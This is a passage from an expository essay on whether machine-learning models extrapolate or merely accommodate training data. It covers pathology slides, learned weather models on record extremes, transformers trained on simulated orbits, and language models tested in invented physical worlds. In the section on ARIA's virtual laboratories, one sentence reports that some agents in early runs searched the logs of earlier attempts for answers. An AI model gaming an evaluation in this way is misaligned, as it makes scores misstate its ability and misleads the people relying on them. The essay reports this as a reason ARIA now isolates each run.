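Pizzochero and Ratti's own figures suggest that the score barely changes between hospitals, although the network made about three times as many ordering mistakes at the second. For correct outputs on held-out slides from the first hospital, the median score was 0.10 at k = 1 and 0.18 at k = 1,000. For the second hospital, it was 0.10 and 0.19. They take this as further evidence that the successes at the second hospital were accommodations. But on their account, the successes at the first hospital are almost pure accommodations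 and those at the second are mixed cases, so a score meant to measure the mixture should differ more between them.

The score is also hard to interpret on its own, because unrelated lists of numbers do not necessarily score 1. If two lists of 512 random numbers between 0 and 1 are each rescaled to length 1, the distance between them gives a score of about 0.5, because all the numbers are positive. A median of 0.11 is still low by comparison, but it does not mean "11 per cent prediction". Pizzochero and Ratti advise using the score only for comparisons.

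The score is more convincing as a warning of likely mistakes, which is also how Bonnasse-Gahot's distances worked. Even the link with confidence is partly a result of the method, since the network calculates confidence from the same 512 numbers. How far a test goes beyond the training data is better measured outside the model where possible, using something such as the release angle of a pendulum or the chemicals in a stain.

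### What success under a shift supports

Pizzochero and Ratti think models can have support even when pure predictions are scarce. They argue that staying correct when the source of the inputs changes is a reason for confidence in a model, because it suggests that the model has found a pattern in the disease rather than one specific to a single hospital. Whewell likewise gave most credit for success with facts of a different kind.

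They also separate novelty from prediction. In their view, a model's novelty lies in the connection it finds between inputs and outputs, such as between the look of a patch and the presence of cancer. The novelty is greatest when no theory had made the connection before, smaller when the model offers a rival to an existing theory, and smallest when it only improves on the existing theory's accuracy.

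### A no-miracles argument for trained models

Philosophers disagree about whether a successful model has captured anything real. In *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism*, Hooker and Hooker (2017) called the outputs of neural networks "naked predictions", numbers with no account of what exists behind them, and thought that the networks' success might favour anti-realism. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues instead that this success would be miraculous if the networks' internal workings did not correspond at least roughly to things in the world.

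Darrell Rowbottom and colleagues gave this argument a probabilistic form in 2024. A model that accurately represents its subject is likely to succeed, and an inaccurate one is unlikely to. If enough models in a field succeed, a successful one is probably accurate, because the success rate indicates how common accurate models are. Suppose 90 per cent of accurate models succeed and 20 per cent of inaccurate ones do. If 55 per cent of all models succeed, half of them must be accurate, and a successful one has an 82 per cent chance of being accurate. If only 34 per cent succeed, a fifth are accurate and the chance drops to 53 per cent. As with scientific theories, nobody has a full count of the failed models.

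Representation usually means that one thing is about another, and it is unclear whether anything inside a network is about proteins or weather. Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel (2026), in *Explaining AI's successes*, therefore argue only that successful models contain "quasi-representations", which would be representations if they were about something. Their example is GraphCast, a weather-forecasting model. They say that anti-realists could also accept this weaker claim.

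Pizzochero and Ratti object that the argument fails on either meaning of "success". If success means making novel predictions in the strict sense, then trained models almost never succeed, however accurate they are, and the first premise is false. If it includes correct answers on inputs from a new source, then the successes are mostly accommodations. Training explains accommodations, so they would not be miracles even if the models' representations were inaccurate.

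The second half of this dilemma is weaker than the first. Training on one hospital's slides explains why a network does well on those slides, but not why it also does well at a hospital that stains its tissue differently, unless the network learned something that the two hospitals' slides have in common. That is close to what Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel want to conclude, and Pizzochero and Ratti themselves say that quasi-representations are much like Dennett's real patterns.

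However, a network could pass this test without detecting the disease itself. Both hospitals might sample or scan slides in a way that happens to correlate with cancer, and a network that relied on this correlation would fail at a third hospital that worked differently. Similarly, Drude's theory of metals gave nearly the right ratio of thermal to electrical conductivity for many metals because its two large errors cancelled in all of them. Testing more metals would not have exposed the errors, but measuring the electrons' heat capacity separately did.

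## Weather models tested on events stronger than their training data

The distance from the training data is easier to measure for a weather event than for a slide from a new hospital. It can be measured by the pressure at a storm's centre or the number of degrees by which a day beats the local record, much as the release angle measures it for the pendulum. Researchers can also compare how learned weather models and well-tested models that solve the equations of physics perform on unprecedented events.

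### What is fitted and what physics fixes

Both kinds of model start from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. A physics-based model divides the air into grid cells and uses Newton's laws and the conservation of mass and energy to calculate how wind, temperature, pressure and moisture change over a short time. It then repeats the calculation until it reaches the forecast date. The same laws hold for weak and strong storms. In a tropical cyclone, for example, they imply that above the lowest layer of air the wind and the pressure approximately satisfy

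g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Here Z is the height at which the air has a given pressure, r is the distance from the storm's centre, V is the speed of the wind around it, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and f is a number that reflects the Earth's rotation. The left side is the inward push of the pressure. Even if no one has recorded such a storm, doubling the wind from 50 to 100 metres per second at 50 kilometres from the centre requires an inward push nearly four times as strong.

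Physics does not fully determine these models. Clouds and turbulence are often smaller than a grid cell, so modellers represent them with approximate formulas, called parametrisations, whose free parameters they tune to observations. A formula tuned on ordinary weather could be wrong in an extreme storm.

A learned model such as Nvidia's FourCastNet replaces the whole calculation with a neural network:

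x(t + 6 hours) = M(x(t), θ)

The state x consists of 20 quantities at each of about a million points around the globe, and θ stands for the network's parameters. Training sets θ by reducing the network's errors on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. A five-day forecast takes 20 steps, with each output becoming the next input, and no physical law constrains the result. But *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out that learned models' training data, and usually their starting conditions, come from combining observations with a physics-based model.

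Record-breaking events test extrapolation because they lie outside the range of past values for their location. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, counted 162,751 heat records over land in 2020, one for each grid cell and time of day at which the temperature passed its 1979–2017 maximum for that month. These were fewer than one in a thousand of the values they checked, so a model could get every record badly wrong and still do well on the usual accuracy scores.

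### Cyclones without strong cyclones in the training data

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested extrapolation directly by removing strong storms from FourCastNet's training data. A gray swan is a physically possible event that is absent from the record. They measured a cyclone's strength by the pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. In ERA5, a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) roughly corresponds to Category 3 or above, and they counted storms below 970 hPa as Category 5.

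The researchers prepared five versions of the data for 1979–2015 and trained five networks on each, starting from different random parameters. They then tested the networks on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, with 51 slightly different starting conditions for each storm.

| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Complete | Fairly accurate, somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter removed, strong storms kept | About the same |
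| All tropical weather below 988 hPa removed, also a quarter of the data | Barely below 980 hPa |
| Strong storms removed in the Western Pacific only | Many Pacific storms well below 970 hPa |
| Strong storms removed in the North Atlantic only | Many Atlantic storms well below 970 hPa |

Without strong storms in their training data, the networks predicted pressures only about 8 hPa below the 988 hPa limit, while a Category 5 storm had to be 18 hPa below it. When a forecast started from a storm already past the limit, the networks weakened the storm. They reduced Hurricane Lee, a Category 5 storm in 2023, to a moderate Category 3. Their forecasts of ordinary weather were as accurate as those of the other networks, so the usual scores did not reveal this weakness.

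These networks' training data included many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, but those storms get their energy differently from tropical storms, and their winds are less closely tied to their pressure. Strong tropical storms from another ocean were much more useful. When Sun and colleagues removed only the Western Pacific's strong storms from the training data, the networks did about as well on 3 of the 13 Pacific test storms as networks trained on complete data, and less well on the rest.

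Even the networks trained on complete data had not learned the physical balance between wind and pressure. Their forecasts violated it within about 200 kilometres of a storm's centre, although the storms in ERA5 follow it. The networks' success therefore seems to come more from strong examples in the training data than from having learned this balance.

The experiment is convincing evidence about how one early model handles large extrapolations. The networks had to extrapolate from Category 2 storms to Category 5 storms with no training examples in between, whereas a model in actual use has Category 5 storms in its training data and would need to extrapolate only slightly to forecast a new record.

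### Dubai's rain and translocation

In April 2024, 60 millimetres of rain fell around Dubai in 12 hours, averaged over a square 100 kilometres across. The highest such total in the training data for that area was 33 millimetres. Two learned models, GraphCast and AIFS, still forecast more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. A third, FuXi, forecast less than 33 millimetres five days ahead but 44 a day ahead.

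*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) explains this apparent extrapolation as "translocation", in which a model draws on events elsewhere that were at least as strong and had similar dynamics. The paper uses "extrapolation" for reaching an unprecedented intensity from weaker events in the same place. The Dubai storm was an extratropical cyclone, a common type of storm outside the tropics, and the training data contained many such storms with heavier rain in other parts of the Northern Hemisphere.

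To find out which explanation was right, they trained GraphCast further on altered data. They capped rainfall in similar storms outside the Dubai area at 30 millimetres per 12 hours and left the Dubai data unchanged. GraphCast's rainfall forecast for Dubai then fell to just above 30 millimetres, although the model still predicted the right pattern of winds and pressure. The cap should have made little difference if GraphCast had relied on weaker local storms.

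This is good evidence that GraphCast's forecast depended on storms elsewhere, but weaker evidence that the model could not have extrapolated. Capping the rainfall meant that very moist, powerful storms produced only 30 millimetres in the altered data, which would also have corrupted any general relation between moisture and rain that GraphCast had learned. The cyclone experiment avoided this problem by deleting the strong storms.

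Weather models can underestimate events within the range of their training data, so a forecast that is too weak is not always a failure of extrapolation. Sun and colleagues also examined five storms with 90 to 100 millimetres of rain, well below the training maximum of 126 for storms of this type. GraphCast forecast only 30 to 60. Sun and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to the tendency of neural networks to smooth out small-scale detail, where the heaviest rain occurs.

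Whether translocation counts as extrapolation depends on the coordinates used, as in the dispute over the convex hull. The storm was far outside the range of Dubai's past rainfall, but if GraphCast represents storms in much the same way wherever they occur, it may have been interpolating between storms from other regions. Sun and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it.

### Record heat, cold and wind

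Zhang and colleagues compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, the main physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The learned models mostly had smaller errors across all weather in 2020, but HRES had smaller errors for record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. The results for 2018 were similar.

The learned models also consistently underestimated how extreme the records were. Their forecasts were too cool for heat records, too warm for cold records and too weak for wind records, and they predicted too few records overall. The errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record, as if the forecasts had a soft cap near the old extreme. For example, a forecast that never went above an old record of 35°C would be at least 1°C too low on a 36°C day and at least 4°C too low on a 39°C day.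 HRES also tended to underestimate heat and wind records, but much less.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, object that this comparison was unfair. Developers often train single-forecast models such as GraphCast to minimise squared error, which makes the best forecast the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of 40°C tomorrow and a 70 per cent chance of 35°C. The average is 36.5°C, which will be too low whenever the hotter day arrives, even if the probabilities are exactly right. Pangu-Weather and FuXi were trained to minimise absolute error instead, which favours the median outcome. In this example the median is 35°C, which is also too low on the hotter day. HRES is a single simulation of one possible outcome, so it can forecast 40°C.

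The remedy is to compare ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that show the range of possible outcomes. Wessel and colleagues compared ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for 2022 with two machine-learning ensembles, GenCast and WeatherNext 2. They also tested the physics-based ensemble with a type of statistical correction that weather services often use. A perfectly calibrated ensemble would score 1 in the last column.

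| Ensemble | Heat records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Records observed for each one forecast, three days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| Physics-based, corrected | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| GenCast | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 0.97 |

On these records, the average of the physics-based ensemble had a typical error of 2.8 to 4.1 degrees, depending on how far ahead the forecast was. The averages of the learned ensembles and the corrected ensemble had typical errors of 1.4 to 2.9 degrees.

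A physics-based forecast can involve a lot of fitting. For each land grid cell and forecast range, the correction adjusts the ensemble's average and spread with six numbers fitted to the forecasts of 2018 and 2019, for a total of about 21 million fitted numbers across the study. The correction greatly reduced the number of missed records, but it forecast more records than occurred.

The ranking depends partly on which record of the weather is treated as the truth. Wessel and colleagues mainly used ECMWF's own analyses, which contained 795,818 heat records for 2022. ERA5 contained 622,799, and only 317,268 were in both. Judged against ERA5, the same learned ensembles had no consistent advantage. They again did better when judged against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, though by a smaller margin. Between 50 and 52 per cent of station records were hotter than every learned forecast,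 compared with 62 to 63 per cent for the physics-based ensemble.

The averaging argument explains some of Zhang and colleagues' result, but perhaps not all. Averaging should matter least in forecasts a day or so ahead, when the possible outcomes are close together, yet they found the learned models furthest behind HRES at that range. Wessel and colleagues accept that their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation. Records are also local. A temperature that breaks London's record would be unremarkable in Seville, so the learned ensembles may have succeeded by translocation, applying what they learned from places where such temperatures are common.

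### Newer models and cyclones

In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (October 2026), Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues evaluated learned ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones and found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, performed best. FGN gave a higher probability to the storm's actual positions than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble did for about 90 per cent of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could compare.

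The learned ensembles still underestimated the strongest winds, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10 per cent of the reference data on average. The learned ensembles' error may come partly from their training data, ERA5, which itself underestimates cyclone winds. However, the relation between wind and pressure was nearly right, with a rank correlation of −0.83 for FGN and −0.88 in the reference data.

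Results from another model suggest that better training data can reduce this error. According to *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, WeatherNext Cyclones was trained on a database of historical cyclones as well as on global weather. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of track, intensity and size were on average as accurate as leading operational models' forecasts with lead times at least a day shorter.

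Newer models have narrowed the gap in practice, and they now seem to be ahead for record heat and cyclone paths. It is less clear that they extrapolate better, because none of these evaluations removed strong storms from the training data. The models could have improved by making better use of the extremes already in it.

### Generating storms that nobody has recorded

In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) tested StormGen, a model that takes the first hours of rain from a storm in south-east Texas and generates possible continuations. They excluded the 96 most extreme storm periods, including Hurricane Harvey, from training and had StormGen generate 32 versions of each. For a typical withheld storm, about a third of the versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak rainfall.

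StormGen can produce storms beyond its training range, but the researchers instructed it to generate an extreme storm, whereas a forecasting model has to predict one without being told to. StormGen also tends to make storms too wet. From a single hour of Harvey's rain, it produced a middle estimate of 268 millimetres for two Houston watersheds over the next 24 hours, compared with 168 in the reference data.

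Other researchers leave at least part of the extrapolation to physics. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, used NeuralGCM, a hybrid that solves equations for the large-scale flow and adds a learned correction for processes too small for its grid. They searched for small changes to the weather of September 2022 that would turn Hurricane Fiona west into the United States, as Hurricane Sandy had turned in 2012. The resulting storm reached 919 hPa, deeper than Sandy's 940 hPa, although the grid was too coarse to represent a hurricane's core. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) also combines machine learning with physics, using Pangu-Weather to supply the conditions at the edges of a regional physics-based model. This extended useful forecasts of 400-millimetre rainfall in the North China floods of 2023 from 3 days ahead to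 8.5 days.

Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, tested a machine-learning weather model both alone and combined with PlaSim, a simplified physics-based climate model. They trained the learned model on 100 years of weather simulated by PlaSim. Alone, it misjudged how often heat waves occur, even those expected every decade or so. They then ran 400 PlaSim simulations and used the learned model only to forecast which ones were heading towards a heat wave. An algorithm copied those simulations, stopped others and adjusted the probabilities to account for this. The resulting frequencies matched those from 50,000 ordinary PlaSim simulations for heat waves as rare as once in 50,000 years, while 400 ordinary simulations were reliable only up to about once in 50 years. The study did not test PlaSim's own approximations, so the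 frequencies of real heat waves may differ.

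## Whether a model that predicts orbits has learned the law of gravity

In tests on record-breaking weather, a model predicts the same quantities it was trained on, but at more extreme values. Researchers have also trained models to predict planets' future positions and then tested them on a different quantity, the force that moves the planets.

### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force

With Kepler's ellipses and his rule linking a planet's distance to its period, an astronomer can say where Mars will be years from now. Newton's law of gravitation gives almost the same positions, but it starts from the force between two bodies of masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r:

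F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Newton's law also explains things that Kepler's rules don't. For example, Jupiter's moon Io is 0.00282 times as far from Jupiter as the Earth is from the Sun, and it orbits in 0.00484 years. In these units, the cube of the distance divided by the square of the period is 0.00096 for Io but 1 for every planet. In Newton's theory this ratio is proportional to the mass of the central body, so Jupiter has a little less than a thousandth of the Sun's mass. The same law also covers tides, comets and falling stones.

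### Ten million simulated solar systems

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a neural network that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's law of gravity. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets and a star of between half and five times the Sun's mass. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, with 109 million parameters to predict the next positions of the star and planets from their earlier positions alone, given at intervals of a week or six months.

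On solar systems that were not in the training data, the predictions had an R² above 0.9999, meaning that they accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation. Compared with assuming that the planets stay where they are, the predictions had a squared error about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead. But the new solar systems came from the same simulation as the training data, and the task was the same.

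### The inductive bias probe

When a few examples leave many answers open, a learner's inductive bias determines which answer it settles on. Vafa and colleagues used this to test for Newton's mechanics. In that theory, everything about a planet's future motion depends on its state, which consists of the masses, the relative positions and the relative velocities. Their inductive bias probe has four steps:

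1. Choose a simple quantity that depends only on the state, and calculate it at one moment in each of 100 orbits.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the transformer on these 100 values, which means training it a little further so that it outputs the new quantity instead of a position.
3. Repeat this with other quantities until there are 100 copies, and record what each one predicts for the same new orbits.
4. Do the same with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state instead of a list of positions, and compare the two sets of predictions.

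The probe compares a learner's answers at pairs of moments. If a planet is in nearly the same state at both, a learner with a Newtonian bias should give nearly the same answer for each, whichever quantity it has just learned. If the states are very different, the answers should usually differ. The probe doesn't score each answer as right or wrong, because 100 examples may fit several reasonable answers.

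The transformer did badly. It often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

An experiment with the board game Othello suggests that such networks instead often learn little more than they need to predict the next step. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on lists of moves until they almost always predicted legal moves, then fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often had pieces of the wrong colour but allowed the same legal moves as the real board.

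### A different force law for every sample

Vafa and colleagues also tested the transformer's predictions of force directly. They fine-tuned it on 1 per cent of the true forces on the planets of our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and used symbolic regression to look for a law in its predictions.

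Symbolic regression is a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. It varies the form of the formula as well as its parameters, whereas ordinary curve fitting adjusts only the parameters. The researcher limits the formula's length and supplies its building blocks, here addition, multiplication, sines, cosines, exponentials and reciprocals. The program combines these in many ways, keeps the formulas that fit best and varies them again.

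Vafa and colleagues ran the search on five samples of 1,000 predictions, each standing for a different galaxy.

| Sample | Formula for the force (up to a constant factor) |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Galaxy 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

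Three of the five formulas don't include distance. The formulas for galaxies 2 and 5 each give a force that always varies by less than a factor of two. Planets in the simulation have average distances from their star of 0.3 to 42 AU, and Newton's force on a planet is almost 20,000 times stronger at 0.3 AU than at 42 AU. When the researchers ran the same search on an oracle's predictions, they found Newton's law in all five samples.

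Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. They may be reading too much into the formulas. One fine-tuned model made the predictions for all five galaxies, and a search that has to return a short formula will return one even if none fits well. The formulas may be fitting the model's errors, as the six-coefficient polynomial fitted the errors in the spring readings. It is safer to conclude that the predictions follow no simple law.

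The fine-tuning data contained enough information to calculate the forces. The data included the true force at two moments in every test orbit, and given one force and the distance at that moment, Newton's law yields the force everywhere else on the orbit. Positions alone would not have been enough, because the force depends on the planet's mass, which has almost no effect on its path. Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions reveal both masses. That transformer did no better, and the search returned a force proportional to m₁/e^r.

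### Bins, noise and memory

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure partly to how the transformer received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate, from −50 to 50 AU, into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own label, as a language model has a label for each word. The bins were only 0.014 AU wide, so little precision was lost. But at the start of training, the labels of neighbouring bins were no more alike than those of distant bins, and the transformer had to learn from the data which bins were close together.

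The transformer only partly learned where the bins are. It represents each label by a list of 768 numbers. Liu and colleagues looked for the weighted sum of these numbers that best matched the bin's true position, and got an R² of 0.86. In the positions estimated this way, a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds. A network that represents distance so poorly would have difficulty calculating a force that depends on it.

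Liu and colleagues therefore trained new transformers that received the coordinates as plain numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Plain numbers are difficult to use because a network forecasting many steps ahead uses its own predictions as input, so small errors build up until the predicted planet falls into the star or flies away. Liu and colleagues reduced this build-up by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, plain coordinates gave better forecasts than bins for every amount of training data they tried.

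They then varied the network's memory, the number of past positions it could use. To see what it had learned, they tried to calculate the force and the measurements of the ellipse from its internal numbers, again using weighted sums.

| Memory | Fit to the force (R²) | Fit to the ellipse (R²) | Long-range forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | about 0.9 | Less accurate |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | 0.998 | More accurate |

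With a long memory, the network seems to fit an ellipse to the past orbit and continue along it, as Kepler might have done, but with a short memory it calculates something very close to Newton's force.

### How much physics the settings supplied

Liu and colleagues describe their settings as general preferences that require little knowledge of the law. That is fair for the plain coordinates and the noise, which would help with almost any moving object. The memory of two positions is different. They chose it because Newton's law is a second-order equation, one that gives a body's acceleration. Over a short time step Δt, such an equation implies roughly

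next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

A network that receives the current and previous positions can compute the first two terms with simple arithmetic. It only has to learn the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. So it is unsurprising that Liu and colleagues found the force inside an accurate network of this kind.

The data also helped, because every star in their simulation had the same mass, while the stars in Vafa and colleagues' simulation differed in mass by up to a factor of ten. A planet at a given position and speed accelerates more around a heavier star, so if the stars' masses varied, two positions would not be enough to predict the next one.

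So the settings supplied part of the physics, that the present position and velocity determine what happens next. The network learned the inverse-square dependence from the orbits alone, and with the same settings it could have learned the force of a spring, which grows with distance. But a scientist studying an unknown force would not know that two was the right length for the network's memory. Choosing the length by forecast accuracy would have led to the wrong choice, since the network with the long memory made better forecasts.

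Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that calculates forces would also work in situations unlike its training data. Their readouts make this plausible but do not test it.

### Reading the force without fine-tuning

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, offer another explanation, that fine-tuning destroys the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. When they repeated the orbit experiment, fine-tuning replaced the network's use of speed and distance, which change along an orbit, with reliance on mass, which is constant. They instead left the network unchanged and fitted a weighted sum of its internal numbers to the force. On systems outside the training range, this weighted sum followed the inverse-square law with a correlation above 0.90, compared with about 0.05 after fine-tuning.

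This is good evidence that a failure after fine-tuning can be partly due to the method. It is weaker evidence that the network had learned Newton's law, because Internò and colleagues fitted the readout to true forces and so had to know what to look for. Vafa and colleagues had also warned that a readout can find information the network doesn't use. In Liu and colleagues' long-memory network, for example, the force was fairly readable too, with an R² of about 0.9, although the network mainly encoded ellipses.

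Machines that act can also perform well despite poor internal forecasts. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, studied systems that learn to control simple simulated devices, including a pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart, and that contain a model of how the device will respond to each action. Some of these systems got high scores even though the internal model's predictions became inaccurate within a few steps. In one system, TD-MPC2, the researchers removed the parts that had learned which actions lead to high scores, so that it had to plan with the internal model alone. When it worked from camera images, its scores on the pendulum and the cart fell sharply.

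### Three worlds with different laws

The training text of large language models includes many statements of Newton's law, but the models don't necessarily apply it. Vafa and colleagues gave three models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the path of a planet and the force at ten points, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the values the models filled in for the other points were poor. Even a correct answer to a physics question may only repeat the training text, so researchers have built imaginary worlds with other laws.

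*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) used three parallel worlds. In one, force is proportional to velocity instead of acceleration (F = mv), so a block moves at full speed the instant someone pushes it and stops the instant they let go. Another follows Aristotle, so heavier objects fall faster and smoke rises because its natural place is above. In "Decay World", every measurable quantity in a closed system shrinks by 1 per cent a second, including the swing of a spring, the temperature of a cup, the spin of a top and the size of an orbit.

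The models received 10 to 12 everyday observations and had to state the rules behind them, rewrite those rules in a usable form, predict new situations and check their own work. Each model ran five times in each world. A run passed only if the rules, the rewritten rules and every prediction were acceptable. In the first two worlds, the rules also had to be well organised.

| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
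|---|---|---|---|
| F = mv | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Aristotle | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Decay World | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

These pass rates understate how well the models predicted. In the F = mv world, the predictions were acceptable in 14 of the 15 runs, and GPT-5.5 failed three runs only because its rules were repetitive or badly organised. Gemini failed because it stated rules from ordinary physics in four runs, though its predictions for the new world were still right in three of them. Aristotle's world is also not new to the models, since their training text describes it, mostly as a mistaken theory.

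Decay World is the most informative of the three. Of 60 numerical predictions, none had the wrong direction, but 23 had the wrong size. Zhang found that the models' most common error was to apply the decay to energy. For example, a spring that starts with a swing of 10 centimetres should have a swing of 3.7 centimetres after 100 seconds. But energy is proportional to the square of the swing, so if energy lost 1 per cent a second, the swing would still be 6.1 centimetres. Models that made this error had described the new world correctly in words but calculated with the old physics. In each world, when models reviewed their own runs that contained errors, they also reported none at least two-thirds of the time.

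### ARIA's virtual laboratories

ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes a test in which an AI system chooses its own experiments, whereas the models in Zhang's test reasoned from observations chosen for them. ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, built a system called Albert, in which a language model plays several roles, such as proposing hypotheses, choosing between them and running experiments. Albert works in five virtual worlds, each with about five hidden rules and three to six instruments, for up to 24 hours. ARIA does not publish the rules, so that they stay out of future training text.

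ARIA scores each world by the number of rules found in the best of three runs. In the world of causal relationships, Gemini 3.5 Flash found every rule and GPT-5.5 found all but one. In chemistry, GPT-5.5 found all five rules and Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. Neither found more than three of the five rules in physics, ecology or genetics. Scores rose considerably over the six months to June 2026. The scores are somewhat generous because ARIA takes the best run and does not penalise false rules, although it gives no credit for partly correct ones. In early runs, some agents looked for answers in the logs of previous attempts, so ARIA now isolates each run.

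In Alloy, a second ARIA benchmark, the goal is a useful result instead of a law. Albert mixes 40 imaginary compounds to make the best material it can, and loses points for each experiment. Letting it write its own programs or remember strategies from earlier runs helped surprisingly little. A high score requires a good search and perhaps a rough idea of which compounds work well together, but not knowledge of the rule by which they interact.

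### Forecasts and explanations scored separately

In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) scored prediction and explanation separately. They built 22 worlds with strange physics, such as gravity that fades unusually fast or invisible particles that pull on visible ones. A model chooses where to release test particles, watches how they move, then submits a program that predicts their motion and a description of the law. To pass, it needs a program that accurately predicts the motion of new particles and a description that scores at least 0.9 out of 1.

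| Model | Typical prediction error | Average explanation score | Worlds passed in five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.002 | 0.59 | 36.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 50.0% |

GPT-5.5's typical error was about a fifth of Claude's, but GPT-5.5 passed fewer worlds. After four rounds of experiments, its predictions kept improving but its explanations did not. Wiemann and colleagues think it tended to choose a law early and then adjust the parameters. Another Claude model graded the explanations, which could have favoured Claude, but that grader rated GPT-5.5's explanations higher when the models had only a few rounds of experiments.

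*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) made the task harder by not telling the models that there was anything to discover. Each model explored simulated rooms of balls and boxes, and 14 of the rooms had one altered law. To make a discovery, a model had to name the correct law and support it with experiments. GPT-6-Astra succeeded in 16.7 per cent of its runs, and the other 11 models never did. When the researchers told GPT-6-Astra to look for altered laws and gave it a clue, its success rate rose to 28.6 per cent. Claude Opus 5 named the correct law in 16.7 per cent of its runs, but none of its reports had adequate experimental support.

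One of GPT-6-Astra's experiments shows that testing a new kind of case can distinguish between two rules when accurate forecasts cannot. A red ball and a blue ball changed colour when they collided, and changed back when they collided again. Either the balls were swapping colours or each was flipping between red and blue. Both rules correctly predict every collision between a red and a blue ball, so forecasting more of these collisions could not show which rule was right. GPT-6-Astra then made two red balls collide, which would leave both red if balls swap colours and turn both blue if they flip. Both stayed red, as the swapping rule predicts.

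## Language models with a past cutoff date as tests of discovery

Real discoveries are harder to use as tests than invented laws. The training text of a modern model includes Einstein's papers and the textbooks that explain them, so a model that derives general relativity may only be recalling it. Some researchers therefore train models only on text from before a chosen date, called the cutoff, and test whether the models can reach discoveries that people made later.

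Training a model with a past cutoff date is harder than telling an ordinary model to pretend that the year is 1900, but Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) point out in *Time Machine Experiments* that such instructions do not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when it bears on the question only indirectly. A model might avoid the word "relativity" and still favour the explanations that turned out to be right.

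### The Einstein test

In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told Big Technology that AI systems still could not invent their own scientific hypotheses. He asked whether a system could have come up with relativity when Einstein did, "with the information that he had". According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026), at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 he proposed training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could find general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

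*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld, 2025) gives more detailed rules, with special relativity as the main example. Developers submit their training procedure before a committee names the discovery, so the developers cannot prepare for it. The system then trains on everything known before the discovery and receives questions that scientists of the time could not answer. It can ask for experiments, and a separate team supplies the results of any that were possible at the time. To pass, it must produce ideas that are formally equivalent to the discovery or that include it. It may also give up, and the questions should not suggest that an answer exists.

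Benrimoh and colleagues exclude discoveries made by luck or exhaustive search, and they count the periodic table as exhaustive search. That seems unfair to Mendeleev, who had to decide which accepted atomic weights were wrong. Excluding the periodic table also removes a discovery whose predictions would be unusually easy to score.

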